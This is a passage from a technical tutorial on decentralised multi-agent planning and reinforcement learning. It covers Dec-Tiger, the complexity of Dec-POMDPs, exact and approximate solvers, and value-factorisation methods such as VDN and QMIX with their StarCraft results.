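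The table can be computed only because the partner's policy is fixed. The 0.7007 combines the chance that the partner also heard "left, left" with the assumption that it then opens the right door. If the partner had a different policy, the same sounds would lead to different numbers.

The same dependence affects action-values. For a single agent, the best value from a given belief onwards doesn't depend on the policy that led there. Oliehoek and colleagues show that in a team, the optimal value of a joint action at a joint history is undefined before the last step unless the planner assumes a joint policy for the steps so far. Each agent must choose one action for its own history that works across all the histories its partner might have. How much weight to give each of the partner's histories depends on the earlier policy.

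Two-step Dec-Tiger shows why a planner can't choose actions for each joint history separately. After both agents have heard "left", opening the right-hand door together would be worth 17.89 on average. But neither agent knows that the other heard "left", and a rule of opening the right-hand door after hearing "left" would also apply when the partner heard "right". Under the best joint policy, both agents therefore listen, for a reward of −2 at this joint history.

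### Measuring the loss in engineering systems

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) measured how far trained teams fall short of a centralised controller. They simulated systems with four components, each maintained by its own agent. A component can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Inspections are sometimes wrong. The team pays for inspections, repairs and the risk of system failure, plus a fixed charge for intervening at all.

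The researchers varied how many of the four components must work for the system to run. The system has no redundancy if all four must work, and three spares if one is enough. The components deteriorate independently, so each agent can keep an ordinary belief about the condition of its own component, but it doesn't know what the other agents know about theirs.

The researchers trained nine reinforcement learning methods ten times each. Two of the methods use a single controller for all four components. In a third, DCMAC, every agent sees all the information but chooses its action separately. The agents in the other six act only on information about their own components, although four of these methods use shared information during training. For comparison, the researchers computed a near-optimal centralised policy with the planning algorithm SARSOP and tuned a simple rule for when to inspect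 and repair. The loss is the extra cost as a percentage of the centralised cost. It is averaged over DCMAC and the six methods whose agents act on local information, using the best run of each.

| Components that must work | Centralised cost | Average loss | Cost of the tuned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 747.54 | 0.3% | 913.03 |
| Three | 303.93 | 2.2% | 358.51 |
| Two | 138.59 | 5.6% | 159.32 |
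| One | 50.41 | 10.3% | 70.19 |

The loss rises with redundancy. When all four components must work, each agent has to maintain its own whatever the others do, but when one is enough, the agents have to settle which components to maintain. In that case, the centralised policy lets the two components that are most expensive to repair fail and maintains the other two. The best team acting on local information maintained the same two, repairing each on its own five-step cycle and never inspecting, and lost 6.3%. VDN and QMIX, two methods that build the team's value from separate scores for each agent, lost 15.4% and 12.5%. The researchers found the same trend with two or three components, without the fixed charge, and with a smaller penalty for failure.

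The percentages exaggerate the trend somewhat, because redundant systems have lower running costs. In absolute terms, the average extra cost rises from 2.0 when all four components must work to 7.8 when two must, then falls to 5.2 when one is enough. Using each method's best run, however, understates the typical loss. The comparison policy may also be imperfect. For the most redundant system, SARSOP's approximate lower bound on the cost is 43.67, well below the 50.41 that the researchers used.

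Much of the loss may have little to do with missing information. In the most redundant system, DCMAC lost 6.8% even though its agents saw everything, while the two methods with a single controller lost 1% or less. Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the effect of limited information with errors in learning. In Dec-Tiger, the difference between the exact values of the best separate and pooled policies shows how much is lost by not sharing information. To make the same comparison here, the researchers would need the cost of the best possible decentralised policy, which they did not compute.

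## Deciding whether the problem can be solved exactly

In principle, a planner could evaluate every deterministic joint policy and keep the best. For the Dec-Tiger problem, this takes an instant with a horizon of two steps, days with four, and far longer than the age of the universe with six. Better algorithms can solve some problems exactly for horizons of more than a thousand steps, but they fail on others at horizons of fewer than ten.

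### Counting the joint policies

An agent's policy tree contains one action for each sequence of observations the agent might have received. Before the first action there is only the empty sequence. Before the second there are |Ω| sequences, where |Ω| is the number of possible observations, and before the third there are |Ω|². Over horizon h, the number of actions in the tree is

1 + |Ω| + … + |Ω|^(h−1) = (|Ω|^h − 1) / (|Ω| − 1)

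Each of these can be any of the agent's |A| actions. If n agents all have |A| actions and |Ω| observations, the number of joint policies is

|A|^[ n (|Ω|^h − 1) / (|Ω| − 1) ]

Dec-Tiger has two agents, three actions and two observations.

| Horizon | Actions in one tree | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
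| 6 | 63 | about 10³⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |

This growth is doubly exponential because the horizon appears in the exponent of an exponent. A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need more than two days to evaluate them all for a horizon of four steps. For five steps, a computer a million times faster would need about 12 million years.

### What NEXP-completeness means

A computer can quickly find the shortest route on a road map despite the enormous number of possible routes, so a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. But Bernstein and colleagues proved that no comparably fast method works for every Dec-POMDP. They studied the problem of deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a target K in a given Dec-POMDP whose horizon is smaller than its number of states. This problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards.

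NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in exponential time, given the right evidence. For a Dec-POMDP, the evidence is a joint policy, which takes exponential time to write down and evaluate. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs have none either. Solving a Dec-POMDP most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved that. A finite-horizon POMDP, by contrast, takes at most exponential time.

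The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle consists of a set of tile types, rules about which tiles may lie side by side or one above the other, and a grid size n. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill an n × n grid under these rules with a particular tile in the corner. A puzzle with n = 1,024 takes little space to write down, but its grid has about a million cells.

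In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two cells at random, one binary digit at a time, which takes 40 steps for this grid. One agent sees only the digits of the first cell, and the other sees only those of the second. Each agent then names a tile for its own cell. The team receives −1 if their answers break a rule and 0 otherwise. The rules are that identical cells must have the same tile, neighbouring cells must have compatible tiles, and the corner must have its prescribed tile.

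Each agent's policy is therefore a plan for tiling the whole grid. The team can guarantee a reward of 0 only if both agents use the same legal tiling, so deciding whether it can earn 0 solves the puzzle. The Dec-POMDP stays small because its state records only the latest digit, a count of the digits so far and a few running checks, such as whether the two cells still match, and not the cells themselves. Because the agents cannot pool their observations, they have to commit to a complete tiling in advance. If they could pool them, they would know both cells and would need only two tiles that suit that pair.

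The problem remains hard even if the joint observation reveals the state. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by adding a third agent that sees the full state but has only one action and no way to tell the others what it sees. The three observations together determine the state, as a Dec-MDP requires, but the original two agents know no more than before. This argument needs three agents, but a 2002 journal version, written with Robert Givan, extended the result to two.

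### Approximation, endless tasks and easier cases

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that finding a joint policy whose value is guaranteed to be within a fixed error of the best is also NEXP-hard. The tiling proof alone does not show this, because a joint policy that fails on a single pair of cells could lose as little as 1/n⁴ on average. Koops (2024), in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, concludes from the 2003 result that no efficient method can always supply both a joint policy and an upper bound close to its value.

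If the task never ends, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question correctly for every Dec-POMDP. With discounting, a planner can avoid this by accepting a small error. In Dec-Tiger with γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 66 change the total by less than 1, so the planner can treat the task as ending there.

Pynadath and Tambe, and Goldman and Zilberstein, identified several restrictions that make the problem easier. The table gives the complexity for a finite horizon and a fixed number of agents.

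| Restriction | Complexity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees the state | P-complete | The team can solve one MDP |
| No agent observes anything | NP-complete | Each policy is a fixed list of actions |
| The joint observation reveals the state, and no agent affects another's movements or observations | NP-complete | Each agent needs only its own current situation and the time |
| The agents pool all observations immediately | PSPACE-complete | The team can solve one POMDP |
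| The joint observation reveals the state, but the agents affect each other | NEXP-complete | Each agent may need its whole history |
| None | NEXP-complete | Each agent may need its whole history |

A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it can solve problems in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. The hardest problems in NP and PSPACE may take exponential time, but not doubly exponential time.

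NEXP-completeness means that every algorithm is slow on some Dec-POMDPs, but a particular task may not be one of them. In the Recycling problem, two robots choose between collecting small cans, collecting large cans and recharging. An exact solver handles 1,500 steps of this problem in under two minutes, because the number of histories it has to distinguish stays constant. The same solver runs out of memory after six steps of a fire-fighting problem with three houses. The 1,500-step problem has far more joint policies, so the number of joint policies is a poor guide to how long a solver will take.

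### Building trees from the last step

Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published an exact dynamic programming method in 2004. It starts at the last step, where each tree is a single action, and makes the trees one step longer in each round:

1. Build every longer tree by choosing a first action and attaching one existing tree to each observation that might follow.
2. Discard any tree that is never needed. A tree is unnecessary if, for every multiagent belief, some other tree does at least as well. A linear program can check this.
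3. Do the same for each of the other agents, and repeat until no more trees drop out. Discarding one agent's trees reduces what its partner might face, which may make more of the partner's trees unnecessary.

When the trees reach the full horizon, the planner values the remaining combinations from the starting distribution and picks the best.

In Dec-Tiger, each agent has three one-step trees, which produce 3 × 3² = 27 two-step trees. In 12 of these, the agent opens a door first and then chooses different actions after hearing "left" and "right". But the sound after a door opens is equally likely to be "left" or "right", so the value of such a tree is the average of the values of two trees that ignore the sound. At least one of those two must be as good as the original, so the planner can discard all 12 and keep the other 15.

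The 15 remaining trees produce 3 × 15² = 675 three-step trees, instead of 2,187 without pruning, and pruning by the same argument leaves 255. Those 255 produce 195,075 four-step trees, compared with more than 14 million without pruning. But the growth is still doubly exponential. Pruning leaves 65,535 of the four-step trees, which produce about 13 billion five-step trees per agent.

The method works backwards, so it uses the starting distribution only at the end. The surviving trees therefore work for any starting distribution, but many of them suit situations a good team would never reach, such as one where the partner is about to open the tiger's door.

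### Searching from the first step

*MAA∗* (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2005) introduced multi-agent A∗, the first heuristic search guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP. The algorithm works forwards, building a tree of partial joint policies that specify what the agents do in the early steps and leave the later steps undecided. For each partial policy, it computes an upper bound on the value of any completion. The bound adds the expected reward from the steps already decided to an optimistic estimate of the reward from the remaining steps, for example by assuming that the agents pool their observations from then on.

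The search always extends the partial policy with the highest bound. It stops when the entry with the highest bound on its list is a complete joint policy, because no other entry can lead to a better one.

Two-step Dec-Tiger shows how much work this can save. The agents have nine possible joint actions at the first step, and each leaves 81 ways to choose the second. The pooled-information bounds are:

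| First joint action | Upper bound over two steps |
|---|---|
| Both listen | 10.82 |
| Both open the same door | −17 |
| One opens a door, the other listens | −48 |
| They open different doors | −102 |

The search extends "both listen" and finds that the best of its 81 completions is worth −4. This is higher than every other bound, so the search can stop without examining the remaining 648 joint policies.

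Longer horizons create two difficulties. The number of ways to extend a partial policy by a whole step grows doubly exponentially, from 6,561 at the third step of Dec-Tiger to about 43 million at the fourth. Loose bounds also make poor partial policies look promising, so the search has to examine them.

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) presents RS-MAA∗, a solver that chooses one action for one history of one agent at a time. In Dec-Tiger, each partial policy then has at most three extensions. The search tree is deeper, with up to 126 levels instead of six for a horizon of six, but the solver can abandon a poor choice before fixing the actions for every other history.

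To tighten the bounds, RS-MAA∗ assumes that the agents share their observations only once, early in the task, and then act separately. Computing such a bound requires solving shorter Dec-POMDPs, so the solver calls itself. It can stop any of these calls after 200 extensions, because the highest bound on the list at that point is still a valid upper bound. The method suits Dec-Tiger because observations shared early become irrelevant once the agents open a door.

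RS-MAA∗ also merges histories, using a technique that Oliehoek, Spaan, Amato and Whiteson developed further in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs*. Two histories of one agent can share an action without loss if they give the same probabilities for the state and the other agents' histories. For example, if both agents have only listened, the order of the sounds does not matter. After five sounds, merging reduces each agent's 32 possible sequences to six groups, according to how often it heard "left". When Koops and colleagues turned merging off, the solver ran out of its 16 GB of memory on seven-step Dec-Tiger, which it otherwise solved in two seconds.

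### Planning over what the agents might know

Another exact approach imagines a central planner who chooses the agents' rules in advance and never sees their observations. For each step, the planner picks a decision rule for each agent that maps the agent's possible histories to actions. To predict the results, the planner needs only the occupancy state, which is the probability distribution over combinations of state and joint history.

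In Dec-Tiger, the occupancy state after both agents listen once is:

| | Both heard left | They heard different sounds | Both heard right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.36125 | 0.1275 | 0.01125 |
| Tiger right | 0.01125 | 0.1275 | 0.36125 |

To compare decision rules for the last step, the planner weights the rewards by these probabilities. The expected reward is −12.18 if each agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard, and −2 if both listen again.

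Let η be the occupancy state and δ the agents' decision rules taken together. The next occupancy state is

η′(s′, h′) = Σ_s η(s, h) · T(s′ | s, δ(h)) · O(o | δ(h), s′)

where h′ is the joint history h extended with the joint action δ(h) and the joint observation o. This update involves no chance. The agents may hear various things, but the planner knows in advance how probable each of them is. The Dec-POMDP therefore becomes an MDP with deterministic transitions, whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are decision rules. The planner can solve it with the usual recursion:

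V_t(η) = max_δ [ Σ_s Σ_h η(s, h) · R(s, δ(h)) + V_{t+1}(η′) ]

The occupancy state, unlike a single joint history, includes everything about the team's earlier policy that matters for the future, so its optimal value is well defined.

The number of occupancy states is infinite, but the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex, meaning it is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions. A planner can therefore use results from one occupancy state to estimate the values of others. Choosing δ still takes a lot of computation, because at the third step of Dec-Tiger there are 6,561 possible combinations of decision rules.

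*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) proves that the planner can choose the rules one agent at a time without losing optimality. The agents still act simultaneously when carrying out the plan. For a given linear estimate of future value, the planner can pick the best action for each of an agent's histories separately. At the third step of Dec-Tiger, this means comparing three actions for each of four histories. Each choice then takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, although that state can grow exponentially with the horizon.

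### Giving each agent a small memory

A complete policy tree for 100 steps of Dec-Tiger would contain about 10³⁰ actions, too many for any robot to store. A finite-state controller replaces the history with a few memory states. At each step, the agent uses its memory state and latest observation to choose an action and its next memory state.

Two memory states are enough for the best three-step Dec-Tiger policy, because the agent only has to remember its first sound while it waits for the second. The best four-step policy requires three matching sounds, so it needs three memory states: "left, left", "right, right" and "mixed".

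In 2026, Sinha and colleagues developed a method for finding controllers of a chosen size. It starts with random policies and works back from the last time step, improving one agent's rule at one step while everything else stays fixed. As in the payoff table with rewards of 2 and 6, such improvements can lead to a poor joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. The method reduces this risk in two ways.

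It starts by maximising a risk-seeking score instead of the expected reward:

(1/λ) · log E[ e^(λX) ]

Here X is the total reward, and a positive λ gives extra weight to high rewards. In the payoff table, if both agents start by playing a 90% of the time and λ = 1, the first agent's scores are 1.9 for a and 3.7 for b, so it switches to b. Its partner then does the same, and the team earns 6. The method gradually lowers λ to zero, so it ends by maximising the ordinary expected reward.

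The method is also conservative: each update mixes the new rule with the old one. Without mixing, agents quickly stop trying some actions, and the situations that would follow those actions get a probability of zero. The method then cannot improve behaviour in those situations. In 100-step Dec-Tiger, the versions without mixing scored −200, the same as listening at every step.

For a fixed λ, Sinha and colleagues prove that no update lowers the score and that the policies converge to a local optimum. With a fixed number of agents, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the memory. The local optimum may still be well below the optimal value, and the published results are the best of five random starts. The table shows how memory affected the value over 100 steps.

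| Memory states per agent | Dec-Tiger | Box-pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −123.01 | 2,228.57 |
| 2 | 120.30 | 2,352.18 |
| 3 | 145.14 | 2,410.70 |
| 4 | 152.04 | 2,421.33 |

The box-pushing problem has two agents that can push small boxes alone or a large box together. It has more states, actions and observations than Dec-Tiger, yet agents with one memory state, which react only to the time and their latest observation, earn over 90% of the best known value. In Dec-Tiger, such agents lose heavily, and even with four memory states the team falls about 19 short of the best known value of 170.91.

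### How far current solvers get

In 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues described RS-MAA∗ as the state-of-the-art exact solver and based their own solver for teams with intermittent communication on it. The table shows the longest horizons RS-MAA∗ solved for six standard problems in Koops and colleagues' 2023 tests, with limits of one hour and 16 GB of memory.

| Problem | Horizon | Best value | Time |
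|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 6 s |
| Fire-fighting, three houses | 6 | −7.18 | 281 s |
| Meeting on a grid | 6 | 3.72 | 96 s |
| Mars rovers | 9 | 24.32 | 160 s |
| Dec-Tiger | 12 | 20.76 | 762 s |
| Recycling | 1,500 | 4,616.48 | 113 s |

The longest previous exact solution of Dec-Tiger covered six steps. But the new solver is not better on every problem. An older version of multi-agent A∗ solved seven steps of fire-fighting in 33 seconds. For the box-pushing result, the new solver needed a tighter bound because it ran out of memory with its usual one.

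Planners can handle longer horizons if a small error is acceptable. FB-HSVI, an older solver based on occupancy states, guarantees a value within 0.01 of the optimum and has solved the box-pushing and Mars rovers problems with a horizon of ten steps.

When a task lasts 100 steps, planners usually give up the guarantee of optimality and look for a good joint policy and an upper bound separately. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) find joint policies by letting each agent remember only its last few observations and discarding the least promising partial policies. They compute upper bounds by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. The table compares their results with those of two other recent methods on 100-step tasks.

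| Problem | Best upper bound | Koops and colleagues, 2024 | Peralez and colleagues, 2024 | Sinha and colleagues, 2026, two memory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 206.4 | 170.9 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Box-pushing | 2,453.4 | 2,433.5 | 2,366.21 | 2,352.18 |
| Mars rovers | 265.7 | 234.1 | 255.18 | 252.63 |

The best box-pushing policy is within 1% of the upper bound, so it can barely be improved. In Dec-Tiger, the gap is 17%, but much of it may be due to a loose bound, because knowing where the tiger is would help the agents a great deal. No method is best on all three problems. On Mars rovers, where two robots must sample or drill at four sites, Koops and colleagues' method does worst, possibly because its search space is larger there.

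Problems with larger teams are even harder to solve exactly. Peralez and colleagues' method handled seven robots in Recycling and five agents in Dec-Tiger over ten steps, while a version that chose all the agents' rules together exceeded the one-hour limit. The reported values are the best from three runs, with no proof that they are optimal.

### When to plan and when to learn

Planning requires T, O and R, the transition, observation and reward functions. Garrido-Merchán points out that the occupancy-state method is exact but needs the transition and observation probabilities for every update, so it does not by itself provide a way to learn from experience. If these probabilities are unknown and too hard to estimate, the team has to learn.

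If the model is known, a designer should first check whether the task belongs to one of the easier classes. If it doesn't, the designer can run an exact solver for horizons of two, three and four steps and count the histories that remain after merging. If the number levels off as the horizon grows, as in Recycling, solving the full horizon exactly may be feasible. If it keeps multiplying, the designer can use an approximate planner and compute an upper bound on the optimal value. The difference between this bound and the value of the planner's policy is the most the team could be losing, and planning can stop once that loss is acceptable.

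Learning is the better choice when the designer has only a simulator, when the observations are too numerous to list, as with camera images, or when the team is too large for any planner. However, coordination remains difficult. Peralez and colleagues tested two methods in which each agent learns separately, and the best run earned −0.78 in ten-step Dec-Tiger, where the optimal value is 15.18. A designer who plans to train a team on a large task should therefore build a version small enough to solve exactly and check that the learning method comes close to the optimal value on it.

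## Learning values that each agent can act on alone

Q-learning works for one agent, so a designer with only a simulator might try to apply it to the team. One learner could estimate values for the team's joint actions, or each agent could estimate values for only its own actions.

### One learner for the team, or one for each agent

A joint learner treats the team as a single agent and applies the usual Q-learning update to a table of values Q(h, a), one for each joint history h and joint action a. Because every combination of actions has its own value, the learner can learn that two actions work only together. But with ten agents and five actions each, the table needs 9,765,625 values for every joint history, and each update searches that many for the maximum. The result is also a pooled-information policy, because the best joint action depends on the joint history, which no agent sees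 while acting.

Independent Q-learning, which Ming Tan studied in 1993, avoids both problems. Each agent keeps its own values Q_i(h_i, a_i), where h_i is its own history, and updates them with the team's reward as if its teammates were part of the environment. The ten agents then need only 50 values between them at each step.

However, each of these values is an average over the teammates' behaviour at the time, so it becomes outdated when that behaviour changes. In the earlier payoff table with rewards of 2 and 6, an agent whose partner usually plays a does better by playing a. If the partner switches to playing b nine times in ten, the expected reward is −8.8 for a and 4.4 for b. Training on stored experience makes this worse, because the store still contains the partner's old behaviour.

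Q-learning's convergence guarantee for a single agent therefore doesn't apply to independent Q-learning. The method can perform well in practice, but Amato says it is an open question under what conditions it converges and what it converges to.

One remedy is for each agent to ignore bad results, assuming that a teammate's exploration caused them. In a method published by Lauer and Riedmiller in 2000, an agent changes a value only if the new estimate is higher. This finds the optimal values if every agent sees the state and nothing in the environment is random. The method would fail badly in Dec-Tiger, because both agents would eventually open the treasure's door by luck, and from then on each would value opening that door at 20 or more, however often the tiger was behind it.

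### Training together and acting apart

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, the algorithm may use all the agents' histories and actions, and often the true state, which a simulator can easily supply. After training, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history.

Amato traces the idea of centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE) to the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to the theory of teams, but he knows of no formal definition. He counts training as centralized if it uses any information or coordination that is unavailable during execution. By this broad standard, even independent Q-learning is a CTDE method if the agents train one shared network.

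CTDE methods fall into two main groups. Actor-critic methods train each agent's policy directly, using a value estimate called a critic to judge whether the agent's actions turned out better than expected. The critic can use all the available information because the agents don't need it after training. Value factorisation instead learns a joint action-value, Q_tot, built from one utility function, Q_i, per agent. After training, each agent keeps its own utility function and uses it to choose actions.

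### The condition that makes separate choices agree

For value factorisation to work, the agents' separate choices must add up to the joint action that Q_tot ranks highest. Son and colleagues named this condition individual-global-max (IGM) in 2019. The utilities satisfy IGM for Q_tot at joint history h if

argmax_a Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax_a₁ Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax_aₙ Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Here argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. Computing the left side requires a search over all joint actions, while the right side requires only one short search per agent. In one StarCraft task described below, 27 agents have 36 actions each, which gives about 10⁴² joint actions but only 972 utilities.

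The shortcut lets each agent find its part of the best joint action without contacting the others. It also simplifies training, where every update needs the highest value of Q_tot at the next step. The algorithm can get this value by evaluating only the joint action that combines each agent's best action.

IGM guarantees that the agents' choices agree with Q_tot, but Q_tot itself may be wrong. IGM also cannot hold for every joint history when the values are those of a team that pools its information. In two-step Dec-Tiger, such a team, having listened once, should open a door only if both agents heard the same sound. An agent that heard "left" would need to rank opening first if its teammate also heard "left", and listening first if its teammate heard "right". But its utilities depend only on its own history, which is the same in both cases.

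### VDN: adding the utilities

Sunehag and colleagues introduced value decomposition networks (VDN) in 2017. VDN makes the joint action-value a sum:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

This satisfies IGM because choosing the largest value of each term gives the largest sum.

VDN uses the team's reward to train only the sum of the agents' utilities. Suppose two agents' chosen actions have utilities of 3 and 1, the team's reward is 1, the agents' highest utilities at the next step are 6 and 4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The sum is 3 + 1 = 4 and its target is 1 + 0.9 × (6 + 4) = 10, so the error is 6. VDN adjusts both agents' networks to reduce this error.

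This process doesn't make either agent's utility an expected reward. Adding 5 to all of one agent's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of the other's would leave every sum and every choice unchanged, so a utility of 3 doesn't mean that the agent contributes 3 to the team.

The sum can be exact if the agents' tasks are independent, as when two robots empty small bins in separate buildings. It cannot represent a task in which the robots get a reward only if both lift a large bin, because one robot's lifting adds the same amount to the sum whatever the other robot does.

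### QMIX: a more flexible combination

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that IGM does not require a sum. It is enough that raising any agent's utility never lowers the joint value:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

The proof takes a few lines. Write Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), where f never falls when one of its inputs rises, and let aᵢ* be the action with agent i's highest utility. Starting from any joint action, replace the actions one at a time:

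f(Q₁(a₁), Q₂(a₂), …, Qₙ(aₙ))
≤ f(Q₁(a₁*), Q₂(a₂), …, Qₙ(aₙ))
≤ …
≤ f(Q₁(a₁*), Q₂(a₂*), …, Qₙ(aₙ*))

Each replacement raises one input or leaves it unchanged, so the value cannot fall. Therefore, no joint action has a higher value than the one the agents choose separately. If f is flat in places, other joint actions may have the same value.

A payoff table in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the converse is false.

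| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 2 | 1 |
| First agent plays B | 1 | 8 |

If both agents give B a higher utility than A, they choose the best joint action, so these utilities satisfy IGM for this table. But no monotonic function of utilities can reproduce the payoffs. If the first agent's utility for B is at least as high as for A, the payoff for B must be at least as high as for A when its partner plays A, but B gives 1 and A gives 2. If its utility for A is at least as high as for B, the payoff for A must be at least as high as for B when its partner plays B, but A gives 1 and B gives 8. QMIX's closest fit to this table still ranks the joint action with payoff 8 highest, but for some other non-monotonic payoffs it picks the wrong joint action.

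QMIX computes f with a small neural network, the mixing network:

Q_tot = w₂(s) · ELU( W₁(s) q + b₁(s) ) + b₂(s)

The vector q contains the utilities of the agents' chosen actions. The ELU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative x into eˣ − 1, so its output always rises with its input. Because the weights W₁ and w₂ are also never negative, the whole expression is monotonic in the utilities. The biases b₁ and b₂ can have either sign.

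Separate networks, called hypernetworks, produce these weights and biases from the state s, and an absolute value keeps the weights from going negative. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, the non-negative weights would prevent Q_tot from falling when any feature of the state increased. In a battle, however, the team's value should fall as the enemy's health increases. Hypernetworks allow this because they let Q_tot rise or fall with any feature of the state.

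### The training loop

The 2020 version of QMIX repeats these steps:

1. **Play an episode.** At each step, every agent's recurrent network takes in the latest observation and the agent's previous action, updates its memory, and outputs a utility for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest utility with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. This ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps.
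2. **Store it.** The algorithm saves the whole episode, including the states and rewards, and keeps the latest 5,000 episodes.
3. **Replay a batch.** It draws 32 stored episodes at random and runs the networks through each from the first step.
4. **Compute the joint value.** At each step, it passes the utilities of the actions the agents actually took through the mixing network.
5. **Compute the target.** The target is y = r + γ Q_tot(h′, a*, s′), where a* consists of each agent's best next action and γ = 0.99. An older copy of all the networks supplies this value, and the algorithm refreshes the copy every 200 episodes.
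6. **Reduce the error.** The loss is the sum of (y − Q_tot)² over the batch. One gradient step adjusts the hypernetworks and the agents' networks together.

Backpropagation multiplies the error by ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i before it reaches agent i's network, so that network changes more in states where the mixing network gives the agent's utility a large weight. In VDN the weights are all 1, so every agent's network receives the same error.

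The agents share one network, which takes each agent's identity number as an input so that they can still behave differently. The mixing network and hypernetworks are needed only during training, when they allow the utilities to be learned from the team's reward.

In a large team, even a low exploration rate affects most of the steps in the stored episodes. Each agent randomises independently, so with ε = 0.05 and 27 agents, at least one agent chooses its action at random in about three steps out of four.

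Researchers have since changed many of these settings. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses an optimised version of QMIX as a baseline, with batches of 128 episodes, eight parallel environments, and ε falling over 100,000 steps. The baseline's targets combine rewards from several future steps with estimated values, whereas the original target uses only one reward and then an estimate. The networks are still small, with 64 units in each agent's recurrent layer and 32 in the mixing network.

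### A game that VDN gets wrong

Rashid and colleagues designed a two-step game to show what the more flexible combination adds. At the first step, only the first agent's action matters. If it plays A, the team receives 7 at the second step whatever the agents do. If it plays B, the second step has these payoffs:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 0 | 1 |
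| First agent plays B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to play B at the first step and then both play B, for 8.

A sum of utilities cannot match these payoffs. In the table, switching one agent from A to B adds 1 if its partner plays A and 7 if its partner plays B, but in a sum the switch must add the same amount in both cases. If all four joint actions are equally common, the best fit adds 4 each time and gives sums of −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, each off by 1.5.

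These sums still rank the best joint action highest, so the agents would earn 8 if the game began at this step. But the error changes the first agent's choice one step earlier, where VDN's target for playing B uses 6.5 as the best available value and its target for playing A uses 7. The first agent therefore plays A, and the team gets 7.

QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly. For example, both agents can give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1, and the mixing network can turn totals of 0, 1 and 2 into values of 0, 1 and 8. The first agent then compares 8 with 7 and plays B.

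Rashid and colleagues trained all three methods for 5,000 episodes in which the agents always acted at random. The table shows the learned values, with the first step discounted by 0.99. For independent Q-learning, it shows the first agent's own values.

| | VDN | QMIX | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, A | 6.94 | 6.93 | 6.96 |
| First step, B | 6.35 | 7.92 | 4.47 |
| Best value after B | 6.51 | 8.00 | 4.50 |
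| Reward earned | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Independent Q-learning undervalues the second branch even more than VDN, because it averages the payoffs of 1 and 8 that follow when the agent plays B. A version of QMIX whose mixing network was a single linear layer also earned only 7, so the gain in this game comes from the mixing function being nonlinear.

The agents deliberately played at random so that they would try everything and only the form of Q_tot could limit them. Random play also makes VDN look worse than it would in ordinary training. If each agent plays B with probability p after the first agent has chosen the second branch, the best-fitting sum for both playing B is 2 + 12p − 6p². This is 6.5 when p = 0.5, but it passes 7 when p reaches about 0.59. By the end of the usual exploration schedule, agents choose their preferred action over 95% of the time, so the estimate would be very close to 8.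 VDN could then find the better branch, as long as the agents still visited it often enough to correct the early estimates.

### The StarCraft results

In 2018, Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on six types of battle in the computer game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The team earns rewards for damaging and killing enemies and for winning. Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. VDN did better, and QMIX did best, especially when the team had several types of unit.

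The trained teams also behaved differently. In battles with two long-range Stalkers and three close-combat Zealots on each side, VDN's team moved to the left and then attacked without regard to position. QMIX's Zealots blocked the enemy Zealots while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance.

The 2020 paper introduced a standard set of 14 battles, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). It also tested COMA, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic, and a simple rule that the whole team attacks the closest enemy. The table shows the percentage of battles won near the end of training, using the median of several runs for the learned methods.

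| Battle | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
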